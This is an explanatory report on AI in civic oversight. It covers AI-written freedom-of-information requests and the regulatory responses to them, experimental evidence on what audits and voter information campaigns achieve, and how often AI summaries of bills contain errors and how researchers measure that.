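| Refused as vexatious or repeated | 208 | 1% |

Only about a quarter of requests produced everything the person had asked for. AI may help people get more out of a partial release.

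About a fifth of the requests were too costly or too unclear. AI could help considerably here, because a tool with information on how a department files its contracts could turn a vague question into a narrow one. It could also tell users when a body doesn't hold the record and suggest another body. FOI officers are finding that current chatbots often do the opposite.

Even after a successful request, understanding the records can be a bigger obstacle than getting them, such as when an agency sends several thousand unsorted pages. With internal emails, inspection reports and unposted contract amendments, the main difficulty is usually getting them, and delay can be as bad as refusal. Adam Marshall, who has litigated requests for news organisations for more than a decade, writes for the Knight First Amendment Institute that many reporters have given up on the US federal law for any work with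 a shorter deadline than a book.

Freedom of information requests sometimes fail because the government can't find the record. Crow describes a journalist's request to Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for the minutes, risk register and project list of its generative AI programme. The department had mentioned the programme's governance groups and registers in its annual report, but it refused the request because it couldn't find the information in three and a half days. Crow says ordinary search software might have fixed this without AI.

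### AI-written requests in 2025 and 2026

Chatbots have made it easier to send requests, and the number of requests has grown. British government departments received 46,545 in 2025, 21% more than in 2024, according to *Asking for more* (Rosenbaum, 2026). Some reports, including *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (Markson, 2026), use the total for all the central bodies that publish figures, which rose from 83,041 to 94,526. Rosenbaum avoids that total because the transfer of millions of military files to the National Archives has distorted it. US federal agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year.

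It is harder to say how much of this growth comes from AI. Rosenbaum thinks AI is probably one cause, since a chatbot may suggest an FOI request to someone who has a problem with a public body, and then offer to write it. Surveys by Ben Worthy of Birkbeck College, which Worthy describes in the same mySociety discussion, partly support this. In early 2025, 30% of the council FOI officers who responded thought they had received requests written with AI, and a year later almost 70% did. But on average they estimated that only 4% of requests were written with AI.

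If that estimate were right, AI would explain little of the increase. Even if none of those requests would have been sent without AI, they would account for a rise of only about 4%. To explain the whole rise at government departments, AI would have to be responsible for about 17% of their requests in 2025. The officers may well be missing the better-written AI requests, and Worthy warns that AI use is very hard to detect. In the United States, Newsroom America reports that David Cuillier of the University of Florida concluded that at least 29% of the Education Department's requests in July 2026 were partly AI-written, compared with almost none before 2025. That share is much higher, but it covers one department in one month, and a person who used AI to tidy up a request might have sent it anyway.

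An ICO poll seems to point to an even larger effect, but its result is hard to reconcile with the number of requests public bodies receive. *Freedom of Information in the news* (Miller, 2026) reports that about 12% of people said they had made an FOI request because generative AI prompted them to. Applied to all British adults, this would mean more than six million people, but councils receive roughly half a million requests a year and central government fewer than 100,000. Perhaps many respondents were thinking of other kinds of enquiry. The ICO's director for FOI told members of Parliament that he couldn't say definitively whether AI had caused the surge in complaints to his office.

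In the first three months of 2026, British government departments received only 2% more requests than a year earlier, and the total for all monitored bodies fell by 10% because far fewer people wrote to the National Archives. If AI alone had driven the jump in 2025, one would expect a bigger rise.

The strain on offices may come more from the content of requests than from their number. Officers told Worthy that AI-assisted requests tend to be extremely long and that it can be hard to work out what the person wants, though a few found them clearer than other requests. People also use AI to write appeals, which take more work than a first request. MFMac's *FOI and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that appeals to Scotland's information commissioner rose by 83% in a year, and that two people sent the commissioner 120 AI-generated appeals within two months. Those 120 appeals are strong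 evidence that even a few people using AI can directly create a lot of work.

The costs are easiest to see in small offices. Chautauqua County, New York, asked for another $105,982 to hire a paralegal and blamed AI for an overload of records requests, according to Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026). But the county could also be getting more requests from data companies, which use AI to exploit the records as well as to write the requests. Margaret Kwoka, a law professor at Ohio State University, estimates that agencies recover less than 5% of the cost of answering commercial requesters.

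### How regulators and legislators have responded

British regulators have mostly told public bodies to apply the existing law. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* says that using AI doesn't make a request invalid, even if the text cites a court case that doesn't exist. Officers may politely correct the mistake, ask for clarification, or help the person narrow a request that would cost too much. They can refuse requests that are meant only to disrupt their work or that repeat earlier ones. The ICO advises requesters to check that a request drafted by a chatbot doesn't cover more than they want. It also confirms that when officials use AI for work, the prompts and answers their organisation holds are open to FOI requests, which could be very useful for auditing how a government uses AI.

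Scotland's commissioner has gone further and may now limit one person to five open appeals at a time in exceptional cases. This restricts the heaviest users without making it harder for everyone else to appeal.

Some American rules are much broader. Indiana now lets agencies charge requesters from other states, serve residents first and refuse requests they suspect are data scraping. A watchdog group that sends every county in Indiana the same question in order to compare them could look like a scraper. California has declared that AI systems are not members of the public. Transparency advocates worry that such rules will also affect journalists, researchers and immigration lawyers.

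Australia shows how weak the evidence for such restrictions can be. The government proposed a bill to ban anonymous requests, introduce fees and cap processing time at 40 hours per request, arguing that automated requests were swamping agencies. The Australian Federal Police said it had detected no AI-generated requests, according to The Nightly's *AFP finds no evidence of AI bots exploiting FOI system*. The Attorney-General's Department's best evidence was an estimate by Services Australia, which runs welfare payments, that AI had written 20% of the requests for personal information it had on hand, according to The Point's *Are freedom of information requests truly out of control* (2025). The government withdrew the bill in March 2026 when it lacked the votes to pass it, according to *Labor's FOI Bill Collapses Under Senate Pressure* (2026).

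The proposed ban on anonymity also wrongly treats information requests like complaints. A signature helps an auditor judge whether an accusation is credible, but an FOI officer can send someone a contract without judging their credibility.

Critics of these restrictions reply that the FOI system was struggling long before chatbots. CJR's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* reports that US federal requests nearly doubled in the five years to 2024 while the number of FOI officers stayed flat. Cuillier found almost no AI-written requests at the Education Department before 2025. beSpacific's *Trump's Education Department Leaves Mountain of Public Records Requests Unaddressed* reports that the Trump administration's staff cuts eliminated all eight positions on one of that department's FOI teams. The Scottish Government has been under a formal intervention by the commissioner for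 nine years because it handled requests poorly.

Public bodies also create some of the work themselves. When people challenge a refusal by British central government, 28% of internal reviews overturn it at least partly. People who ask for a review probably have stronger cases, so this rate can't be applied to all refusals. Rosenbaum thinks the incentives are bad, because officers fear trouble if they release too much and get little blame if they withhold too much. The Cabinet Office spent £15,000 on legal fees in a failed attempt to keep one set of records from him.

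The critics are right about the history, but an office that was already behind would struggle with even a small increase, as Worthy points out about the 4% estimate. Kwoka and David Hamilton, the Scottish commissioner, would prefer public bodies to publish more records before anyone asks, and the ICO suggests using AI to find the records people request most often. For the road contract, the town could post each amendment beside the original, so that neither the resident nor the data companies would need to write to the clerk.

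## What audits and information campaigns have changed

Once the town has posted the amendment beside the contract, anyone can work out that it paid the road firm $30,000 over the cap, but knowing this may not change anything. Economists and political scientists have used large field experiments and lotteries to study what happens when accurate information about a government's performance reaches auditors, prosecutors, voters or patients. Audits by government professionals usually reduced corruption modestly, while campaigns that only informed citizens mostly changed very little.

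### Auditors and villagers on Indonesian roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) compared both approaches in 608 villages in Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical grant for this work was about $8,800, more than an average village's annual budget. The government audit agency normally checked about 4% of these projects. Olken randomly chose some villages and told them, before building began, that auditors would definitely come and present their findings at an open village meeting.

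Olken used a team of engineers, separate from the auditors, to measure theft. They dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much material it contained, then asked suppliers about prices and workers about their pay. They also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost in honest construction. Olken calculated the missing money as the gap between the team's cost estimate and the village's accounts, which averaged about 24%.

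In villages not promised an audit, 27.7% of spending on the roads was missing. The promise cut this by about eight percentage points, or roughly 30%. One estimate, for the roads alone, is only 4.8 points and could be due to chance, but the estimates that include culverts and retaining walls are close to nine points. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, because the effect was about the same in villages that auditors visited both during and after construction as in those they visited only afterwards.

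Olken also tried to strengthen monitoring by villagers, again in randomly chosen villages. Project leaders already had to account for their spending at public meetings, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head usually decides who gets one. Olken's team handed out 300 or 500 invitations for each meeting. In some villages it added anonymous comment forms and read out a summary of the replies. Attendance rose by about 40%, and people at the meetings became more likely to bring up corruption. But missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

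Wages were an exception, as the invitations cut missing labour spending by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the method. Officials typically stole wages by persuading people to work as volunteers and then billing the project for their pay, so a worker who exposed this could hope to get some money. Nobody had a similar reason to count truckloads of rock, even though materials made up most of the cost. A civic audit tool makes the truckloads easier to count, but it doesn't give any individual resident a stronger reason to care how many there were.

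The same measurements show a serious limit of any audit that relies on documents. Villages reported almost exactly the right prices, and all of the missing money came from false quantities, which could be detected only by digging up the road. A village might report 100 truckloads of gravel at the market price and use only 75. If the receipts were also false, a language model that compared them with the ledger would correctly report a match.

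Paperwork was still a useful clue to missing money. When auditors scored each village's records, a score one standard deviation better (a fairly large difference) was associated with 5.5 points less missing money. The auditors found some problem in 90% of villages, but mostly things like missing receipts or tenders that nobody had put in writing. These were good leads, but they didn't prove theft. Olken thinks this may help explain why almost 20% of the money was still missing even where an audit was certain.

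Some officials may also have switched to favours that the auditors didn't check. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road; the average for all households was 30%. Olken considers this suggestive evidence of nepotism, although project heads may have wanted workers they trusted.

### Brazilian mayors, voters and judges

Brazil has tested what happens when audit findings become public. In 2003 the federal audit office began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for about ten days. It then published a summary online, gave it to the media, and sent the full report to prosecutors and the local council. In São Francisco do Conde, for example, the auditors found that the municipality had paid a firm R$5 million for nine kilometres of road that should have cost about R$1 million.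 The firm had no construction experience and had paid another company R$1.8 million to do the work. It later emerged that the firm had given the mayor's family an apartment.

A random draw determined whether each audit report came out before or after the October 2004 elections. Ferraz and Finan used this timing to study 373 first-term mayors in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008). They counted the rigged tenders, diverted funds and inflated bills in each report, then compared mayors with the same count whose reports came out before the elections with those whose reports came out after.

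On average, mayors whose audits were published before the election were 3.6 percentage points less likely to win re-election, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect varied with the number of violations. From a base of about 40%, publication cut the chance of re-election by 7 points for mayors with two violations and by almost 14 for those with three. Voters seem to have assumed that their mayor was somewhat corrupt and to have punished only those who turned out to be worse than that.

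Local radio made the effects much larger. In places with one AM station, a report of three violations lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 16 percentage points, compared with about 4 points in places without a station. Where there was a station and auditors found no corruption, publishing the audit raised that chance by 17 points.

The general pattern is plausible, but the exact figures are uncertain. The lottery makes the comparison of timing very credible, but radio stations weren't assigned at random. Ferraz and Finan found that income, education and political competition couldn't explain the radio result, but towns with radio stations may differ in other ways. The effect of severity is also fragile, because it isn't significant in a simple model of all 373 mayors and becomes significant, at a lenient threshold, only when the 11 with more than five violations are excluded.

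Elections may not be the main way these audits discourage corruption. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) used later rounds of the lottery to compare municipalities facing their first audit with those that had been audited before. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of later legal action by 20%. The chance of legal action was only 3% to begin with, according to *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, so the increase was about half a percentage point.

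Using a mathematical model of mayors' choices, Avis and colleagues attributed 72% of the fall in corruption to mayors' fear of legal and other non-electoral consequences. Unlike the 8% figure, this one depends on the model's assumptions, but it fits J-PAL's report that the legal effect was concentrated in municipalities with their own judiciary district. Corruption also fell by 7.5% when auditors visited a neighbouring municipality, in places with AM radio, but there was no sign of a fall in places without local media. Radio may therefore discipline mayors by alerting them to audits, as well as by informing voters.

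Past audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as misfiled documents or badly stored supplies. This matters for civic audit tools because many oddities in a town's records are probably mistakes. The unauthorised $30,000 in the road contract, for example, came from a flood and sloppy paperwork, and the threat of legal action is unlikely to prevent such cases.

Most of the related studies that Avis and colleagues summarise in a 2016 draft of the article agree that the risk of an audit matters. Zamboni and Litschig studied an experiment in which the Brazilian audit office warned 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of purchases that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%. In Puerto Rico, Bobonis and colleagues found that audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption for a while, but the effect had faded by later rounds.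 Unlike the Brazilian lottery, the Puerto Rican audits weren't random, so politicians could anticipate them.

Di Tella and Schargrodsky studied an intervention closer to what a civic audit tool might do. The government of Buenos Aires circulated information on what its hospitals paid for identical supplies, and prices fell by 15%. Software can easily make this kind of comparison, but the government made it during a crackdown on corruption, when hospital managers had unusually good reasons to take notice.

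### Patients and clinics in Uganda

The most famous successes of citizen monitoring come from Uganda. Reinikka and Svensson studied an information campaign there about government grants that officials were diverting from schools. Ferraz and Finan report that the campaign led schools to receive a 13% larger share of the money they were entitled to. This wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes in the same years may have contributed.

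Björkman and Svensson's *Power to the People* (2009) reported a randomised trial in which communities received information about their local health services and guidance on how to monitor them. The trial found large improvements in infants' weight, child survival and immunisation, and it made community monitoring very popular among aid organisations. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira's *Information Improves Provider Behaviour* (2018) repeated the analysis and confirmed that staff had changed their behaviour and people used the clinics differently.

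About ten years after the original trial, a team copied its design as closely as it could on a larger scale. *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports the results from 187 health centres and 7,288 households. Facilitators gave each community a report card that compared its health centre with the district average. About 100 people attended a typical meeting to discuss the card and draw up a plan. Staff made their own plan, and the two groups then met to agree on what each would do. The facilitators came back every six months to check on progress.

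After 20 months the quality of care had improved by 0.07 standard deviations and patients' satisfaction by 0.08, both well below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a small effect. The clearest practical gain was that health centres were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs. The team found no effect on child mortality or on how much people used the centres. The programme was meant to work by getting citizens to put more pressure on staff, but the team found no sign that they had.

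Fewer than a fifth of households in the treated villages had heard of the meetings. Raffler and colleagues doubt that this was the main problem, since 100 determined people should be enough to make a fuss. They point instead to patients' lack of power, since patients had no way to punish a nurse who didn't turn up. Patients also couldn't tell from the report card whether poor care was the nurse's fault or the result of missing staff and supplies, and staff could always blame the ministry.

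Local government officials had some authority over the staff, and in places where they attended the meetings, the improvement in the quality of care was almost twice as large. The officials chose which meetings to attend, and the team hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so the result is only suggestive, though it is consistent with Olken's results.

A different explanation for the gap between the two trials is that Ugandan health care had improved in the meantime. In the newer trial, child mortality did fall among the health centres where it had been highest at the start. Similar trials elsewhere also tended to find larger effects where conditions were worse. If this is right, a town with chaotic accounts may gain much more from outside scrutiny than one that is already fairly well run.

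### Telling voters before an election

One might expect information to matter more for mayors and legislators, who face voters, than for the Ugandan health centres, which answer to a ministry. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) describes the most thorough test of this, a set of coordinated trials called Metaketa I. Seven teams agreed on a common design and published their plan for the combined analysis before they saw any results. They also promised to publish whatever they found, because journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect.

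Six of the trials went ahead, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. Within two months of an election, each team gave randomly chosen voters accurate, non-partisan information about their politicians by flyer, text message or video. The information covered how much a legislator took part in the assembly in Benin, for example, and misuse of municipal money in Mexico. It also compared each politician with others. Most teams had asked voters beforehand what they believed about their politicians, so the researchers could tell whether the information would be good or bad news.

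Neither good nor bad news had a detectable effect on votes. Good news raised support for the incumbent by an estimated 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fits the data) from −2.0 to 3.2. The estimate for bad news was also positive, at 0.4 points, with an interval from −2.8 to 3.5. The teams had enough data to detect a change of about 5 votes in 100. They also tried 18,886 variations on the analysis, and fewer than 1% showed a statistically significant effect on vote choice.

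Before they received the information, the voters' beliefs about politicians had almost no relation to the politicians' actual records (a correlation of 0.05). But the information didn't change how they rated politicians' honesty or effort. In some of the trials, many people had trouble understanding it.

This is hard to reconcile with the large effects in Ferraz and Finan's study, especially since one of the six trials told Brazilian voters whether auditors had rejected their mayor's accounts. The severity of the corruption reported may explain some of the gap, since Ferraz and Finan also found no clear effect on average. The way voters received the information probably explains more. The trials gave each voter a private message, but a radio report reaches thousands of people who know that their neighbours have heard it too. Politicians can also use public audit findings in their campaigns.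 In the small Brazilian city of Viçosa, the mayor's opponent publicised the audit with pamphlets and a large screen in the town centre, and won by 200 votes.

### What separates success from failure

Information plausibly works if it is surprising and relevant, arrives in time, comes from a trusted source, and reaches both many people and someone with power. These studies provide much weaker evidence for some of these conditions than for others.

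The evidence is strongest for the importance of having someone with power respond. Olken randomly assigned both audits and citizen participation, and the audits worked much better. But the auditors had expertise, access to the records, the right to inspect the road and some power to cause trouble, and we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. The evidence for the role of Brazilian judges comes partly from a model, and that for Ugandan officials comes from an unplanned comparison.

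Elections can also supply the power. In Indonesia, the audits seemed to work best on village heads who would face re-election within two years. Raffler and colleagues discuss an experiment by Grossman and Michelitch, which found that Ugandan politicians worked harder when voters received information on their performance, but only in competitive constituencies. But Metaketa I found no evidence that the closeness of an election changed how voters responded. Both results could be right if politicians overestimate how strongly voters will react.

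There is good evidence that wide coverage matters, but nearly all of it comes from places that happened to have radio. Three of the Metaketa teams tested it more directly by showing the information to voters in public. Dunning and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance. They found a large effect for good news, though most of it came from a single trial, and no effect for bad news.

It is harder to judge whether surprise matters. The Brazilian results suggest that voters react when a mayor is worse than they had assumed. But in a planned test, Metaketa I measured the gap between voters' beliefs and the facts, and a bigger gap didn't lead to a bigger effect. Surprise may matter only when the news is serious enough, such as a third rigged contract rather than a mediocre attendance record, but this is a guess made after seeing the results.

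There is little direct evidence about timing. The Metaketa messages arrived shortly before an election and had no effect, so good timing isn't enough. Olken warned every audited village before construction started, which makes sense if the aim is to deter theft, but had no comparison group that was warned later.

The case for a trusted messenger is the weakest. In an analysis they hadn't originally planned, Dunning and colleagues found no sign that the information worked better on voters who considered its source credible. Trust could still matter for other audiences, such as an auditor who has to choose among 500 complaints.

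### What carries over to AI tools

None of these studies tested an AI tool, so applying their results to one requires inference. But the people in them received mostly correct information, so the results give some idea of how much a civic audit tool could achieve if it never made a mistake.

A tool that sends facts to voters would probably not change much. The Metaketa messages were accurate, local and fairly simple, which is about the best one could hope for from an automatic summary of a mayor's record. If a group used AI to text such a summary to 20,000 residents, very few would probably change their vote.

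This limit may not apply to people who look for information themselves. The voters in the trials hadn't asked for it, whereas someone who opens a civic audit tool already has a question and may be more willing to act on the answer. Few people may use such a tool, but a reporter or opposition candidate who finds something serious can publicize it, as happened in Viçosa.

The results are more encouraging for tools that make official audits more likely. Olken raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%, which is expensive with human auditors. Software could cheaply read every town's paperwork and flag where auditors should look. In Indonesia, paperwork problems were associated with missing money, so even imperfect leads might be better than choosing towns at random. But auditors would still have to visit some towns at random, so that officials with tidy but false records also risk being caught.

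A group that wants to deter misuse as well as expose it should also tell officials about the checks before they spend the money, because checks they don't know about can't influence their decisions. The group should keep the exact tests secret, though, so that officials can't game them. Brazilian mayors similarly knew that auditors might come but didn't know when.

These studies offer very little evidence about the harm of wrong information. The Metaketa teams had committed to telling voters only the truth, and no responsible researcher would invent a scandal before a real election. But the Brazilian results suggest how serious the harm could be. If a mayor in a town with a radio station loses 16 points after a true report of three violations, a false report could plausibly do as much damage, because listeners can't tell the difference. A false all-clear could be just as harmful. An honest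 mayor in such a town gained 17 points from a clean report, and a dishonest one might gain a similar amount if a tool checked every receipt but missed that the gravel wasn't there.

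## Summarising bills, laws and public meetings: kinds of error and how often they occur

The voters and villagers in those studies mostly received correct information. Residents who ask a language model to summarise a bill can't be sure they will. They can catch an invented rule by checking each sentence of the summary against the bill, but this won't reveal an omission, even of the most important clause.

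### One bill and six kinds of error

Imagine a state with a Public Works Act. Section 12 requires towns to invite competing bids for any public works contract worth more than $50,000. Section 30 requires them to publish every payment they make under a public works contract. A legislator then introduces this bill:

1. In section 12 of the Public Works Act, replace "$50,000" with "$250,000".
2. In section 2 of that Act, at the end of the definition of "public works contract", add "but not a contract for emergency repairs".
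3. With the state auditor's approval, a town may pay a contractor up to 20% of the contract price in advance.
4. This Act applies to contracts signed on or after 1 July 2027.

An AI summary of these four clauses could go wrong in at least six ways.

| Kind of error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "The bill creates a $10 million road repair fund." | The bill contains no fund. |
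| Contradiction | "The bill bans advance payments." | The bill allows them. |
| Lost qualifier | "Towns will be able to pay 20% of the price in advance." | They also need the state auditor's approval. |
| Wrong scope or date | "From July 2027 the new rules will cover all contracts." | They will cover only contracts signed from then on. |
| Material omission | The summary never mentions emergency repairs. | Towns could award these contracts without competing bids. |
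| Slanted framing | "The bill frees towns from pointless red tape." | Nothing in the bill shows that the bidding rules are pointless. |

Invented details are probably the easiest errors to catch, although they get most of the attention. If a summary includes an invented figure of "$10 million", anyone can search the bill for it and find nothing. A missing qualifier is harder to notice because the figure it applies to, such as 20%, is in the bill, and a hurried reader may find the number and check no further.

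A summary can be slanted by what it leaves out, even if every sentence is true and neutrally worded. Mentioning the auditor's approval but not the emergency repairs makes the bill look carefully supervised, while doing the reverse makes it look like a gift to the mayor's friends.

### Why bills are harder than news articles

A bill can depend on another document for much of its meaning, whereas a news article usually contains most of what a reader needs to understand it. A model given only the bill can report faithfully that a figure in section 12 will rise from $50,000 to $250,000, but that summary is useless to a resident who doesn't know what the figure controls.

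To find out what the bill would do, a person or a tool has to:

1. get the Public Works Act as it stands today, with every earlier amendment included;
2. make the bill's changes in that text;
3. search the Act, and any other law that borrows its definitions, for each place where a changed term appears;
4. compare what towns must do and may do before and after.

Clause 2 doesn't mention payments or publication, but the search for changed terms shows that it affects what towns must publish. Section 30 applies only to public works contracts, so once emergency repairs stop counting as public works, towns no longer have to publish what they pay for them. In the road contract example, the resident found the $30,000 overrun in a published ledger. Under this bill, a town could put its flood repairs into a separate emergency contract and leave those payments unpublished.

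A model without the Act may fill the gap from its training data, which will work better for a famous federal statute than for an obscure state one. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared the output of six models with the official reasoning behind bills in the Romanian parliament. It concluded that confabulation (plausible but invented material) was a greater risk than a consistent ideological lean, and that it depended on the task and on how well the training data covered the subject. If this holds more widely, it counts against Karpathy's hope that AI will help most in local government, because training data probably contains little about any one county's ordinances. A tool that retrieves the ordinances would have less need to guess.

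### How researchers measure faithfulness

Suppose a tool summarises the bill like this: "From July 2027, towns will need competing bids only for contracts above $250,000, and they will be able to pay a fifth of the price in advance." A checker first splits the sentence into separate claims:

- the changes start in July 2027;
- towns will need competing bids only above $250,000;
- towns will be able to pay a fifth of the price in advance.

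The checker then compares each claim with the source and labels it as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The bill supports the date. It doesn't support the claim about competing bids, because the words "competing bids" appear only in the existing Act. A strict checker will also fail the claim about advance payments because it leaves out the auditor's approval, so the summary scores one claim out of three.

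The same summary's score rises to two in three if the checker also has the Act. Tests that allow only one source document therefore penalise the background that makes a bill summary useful. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in science news. Human-written summaries scored below the average for AI models when the checker used only the source document, but their scores recovered when it could consult outside knowledge. Liu and colleagues think people more often add outside material to give context, while models more often make it up.

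The meaning of an accuracy figure also depends on whether researchers count sentences or whole summaries. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of news articles by the AI features in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. A language model split the summaries into sentences and judged that the articles fully supported 82.8% of them. Other researchers count a whole summary as a failure if it contains one unsupported claim. If errors occurred at random across sentences at the same rate, a five-sentence summary would be fully supported only about 39% of the time, so an "accuracy of 83%" can describe either a fairly good tool or a poor one.

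Human checkers are the usual standard, but they can disagree widely. For *FaithBench*, a benchmark that tests error detectors, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) asked 11 people, most of them specialists in the subject, to mark hallucinations (statements that the source contradicts or doesn't support) in AI summaries. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as 0. After the checkers discussed their differences, it reached about 0.75 for the clearest categories.

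Some of the disagreement was about what should count as an error. Bao and colleagues therefore separated "unwanted" hallucinations from "benign" ones, which aren't in the source but are true or sensible enough that a reader would accept them. They labelled a case "questionable" when its classification depended on whom they asked. In an audit, even a benign addition needs its own source, because the person or body being audited can fairly ask where it came from.

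### Can a model mark another model's work?

Human checking is slow, so most large tests use a model judge, which is a language model or a smaller specialised detector that scores another model's output. *FaithBench* tested such judges on hard cases. Bao and colleagues chose short passages on which popular detectors disagreed about the summaries, and ended up with 660 summaries by ten models. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries a detector catches and the share of good ones it passes. The best detector scored 58%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

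Detectors do better on less contentious material. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested many detectors on four collections of summaries. On meeting summaries, the best judge had a balanced accuracy of 83%, while a widely used open detector reached at most 69%.

Tamber and colleagues then built FaithJudge, in which the judge is given other summaries of the same article, with human checkers' notes on their errors, before it scores a summary. With these notes, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84% on the *FaithBench* cases, compared with 69% for the best result without them. It still missed 74 of the 396 summaries that people had labelled unwanted and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 good ones.

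FaithJudge works well for ranking models on a fixed set of articles, because people only have to mark the sample summaries once. It is of little use for a newly introduced bill, because nobody has marked any summaries of it yet.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that model judges are biased towards long answers, and that the order of the options and the wording of the instructions can sway them. Liu and colleagues add that models tend to overrate text that resembles their own. Their study excluded each model's marks from the scores of its own summaries.

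Karp and colleagues tested three models on public procurement law, a subject close to what a contract auditor needs to know. They used the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models had done fairly well in preliminary tests on past papers, and their scores on the multiple-choice section of the real exam were satisfactory. But all three failed the written judgment, and a model used to grade their answers often gave different marks from the official examiners. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may well pass. The disagreement over marks is more worrying, because a team that relied on the model grader might not have known that its models had failed.

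It isn't clear whether a judge does better when it checks claims separately. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o averaged 73% when it checked claim by claim and about 77% when it read the whole summary, though the instructions also differed. Splitting may sometimes remove context that a claim needs. In *Thomson*, a technical report from Thomson Reuters, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) found a large benefit in legal question answering. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with those of four legal experts when it gave each answer a single overall score, and 0.78 when it broke the assessment into parts.

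The method, DeCE, starts from a reference answer and separates the points an answer must contain from those that would just be helpful. The judge then calculates the share of the model's claims that are correct and relevant, and the share of the required points that the model covered. For the public works bill, an expert might require three points: the higher bidding threshold, the exemption for emergency repairs and the advance payments. A summary that accurately describes only the threshold and the payments would score 100% for its claims but 67% for coverage.

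This makes DeCE one of the few methods here that can catch a material omission. Its automatically generated criteria also seem fairly sound, since experts who reviewed them thought only about 12% needed revision. But someone has to supply a good reference answer for each document, which is practical for 50 test bills but probably not for every bill a legislature considers.

### Vectara's league table

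Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, publishes one of the best-known measurements of faithfulness. Its staff also did much of the work on *FaithBench* and FaithJudge. The company has published unflattering results about its own detectors, which is reassuring, but it benefits when people worry about hallucinations.

Vectara has each model summarise about 7,700 texts on subjects that include law, politics and finance. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), or very roughly 24,000 words. Vectara instructs the model to use only the text provided, draw no inferences and keep the summary within 20% of the original length. Its detector then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of completed summaries that score below 0.5. Vectara reports refusals separately, so readers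 can see whether a model got a low rate by declining the difficult texts.

When Vectara launched this version of the test in November 2025, the best model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with hallucinations in 3.3% of its summaries. Several models that reason at length before answering did much worse. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Developers have since released new models, so these figures are a poor guide to the tools people use now. Rates were also higher for long texts and for complex ones. That pattern is more likely to last, and bills are often both long and complex.

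A small, cheap model beat the more capable ones, possibly because reasoning models draw more inferences, which the instructions forbid. But telling a resident what clause 2 would do requires an inference, so the model with the lowest error rate may not be the best one for explaining a bill.

The rates also depend on the detector. A summary that scores 0.49 fails and one that scores 0.51 passes, though they may not really differ, and a different cut-off would change every model's rate. Rates vary with the judge and the texts too. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports rates on the 2025 FaithJudge leaderboard ranging from about 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 21% for the open model Qwen2.5-72B.

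Neither table measures omissions. "This bill amends the Public Works Act" is a faithful summary of the bill above, and a detector should give it a perfect score. A developer who optimised a civic audit tool only for such a score could easily end up with summaries that are accurate but contain very little information.

### Evidence on laws and bills from 2026

Liu and colleagues give a better idea of how current models' summaries compare with good human ones. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five collections of documents, one of which is European Union legislation in 24 languages. Three crowd workers rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it.

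In head-to-head comparisons, the raters ranked the human summary above the AI one 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. They also rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on five-point scales for informativeness and faithfulness. But they found the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent than the human ones, which could mislead readers who judge reliability by how well a summary reads. These figures combine all five collections, so the gap for legislation alone could be larger or smaller. Crowd workers may also miss legal errors that a lawyer would notice.

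Models also followed the order of the source more closely than people did, and they compressed it less. This could be a particular weakness with bills, because legislators don't put clauses in order of importance. In the public works bill, the change with the widest effects is a few words added to a definition. A person who understood that change might put it first, but a model that summarises the clauses in order may give it the same space as the start date, or drop it to save room.

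Chen and colleagues tested ten large models on legal summaries, including summaries of federal and Californian bills. An automatic judge gave them overall scores between 82.5 and 90 out of 100. A much smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, got 89.4. That result is encouraging for a watchdog group with little money, but it also suggests that the test no longer separates good models. Readers also can't tell from an average of 90 whether a model lost points for clumsy wording or for omitting an exemption.

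There is less evidence on political slant. The browser study found that AI summaries reduced the political bias and negative emotion in news articles. That may be welcome in news, but bills are already written in dry language, so slant in their summaries is more likely to come from the choice of what to include. For public meetings, a calmer tone can mislead. For example, "residents raised concerns" doesn't adequately describe 40 residents shouting at the council about a rezoning plan.

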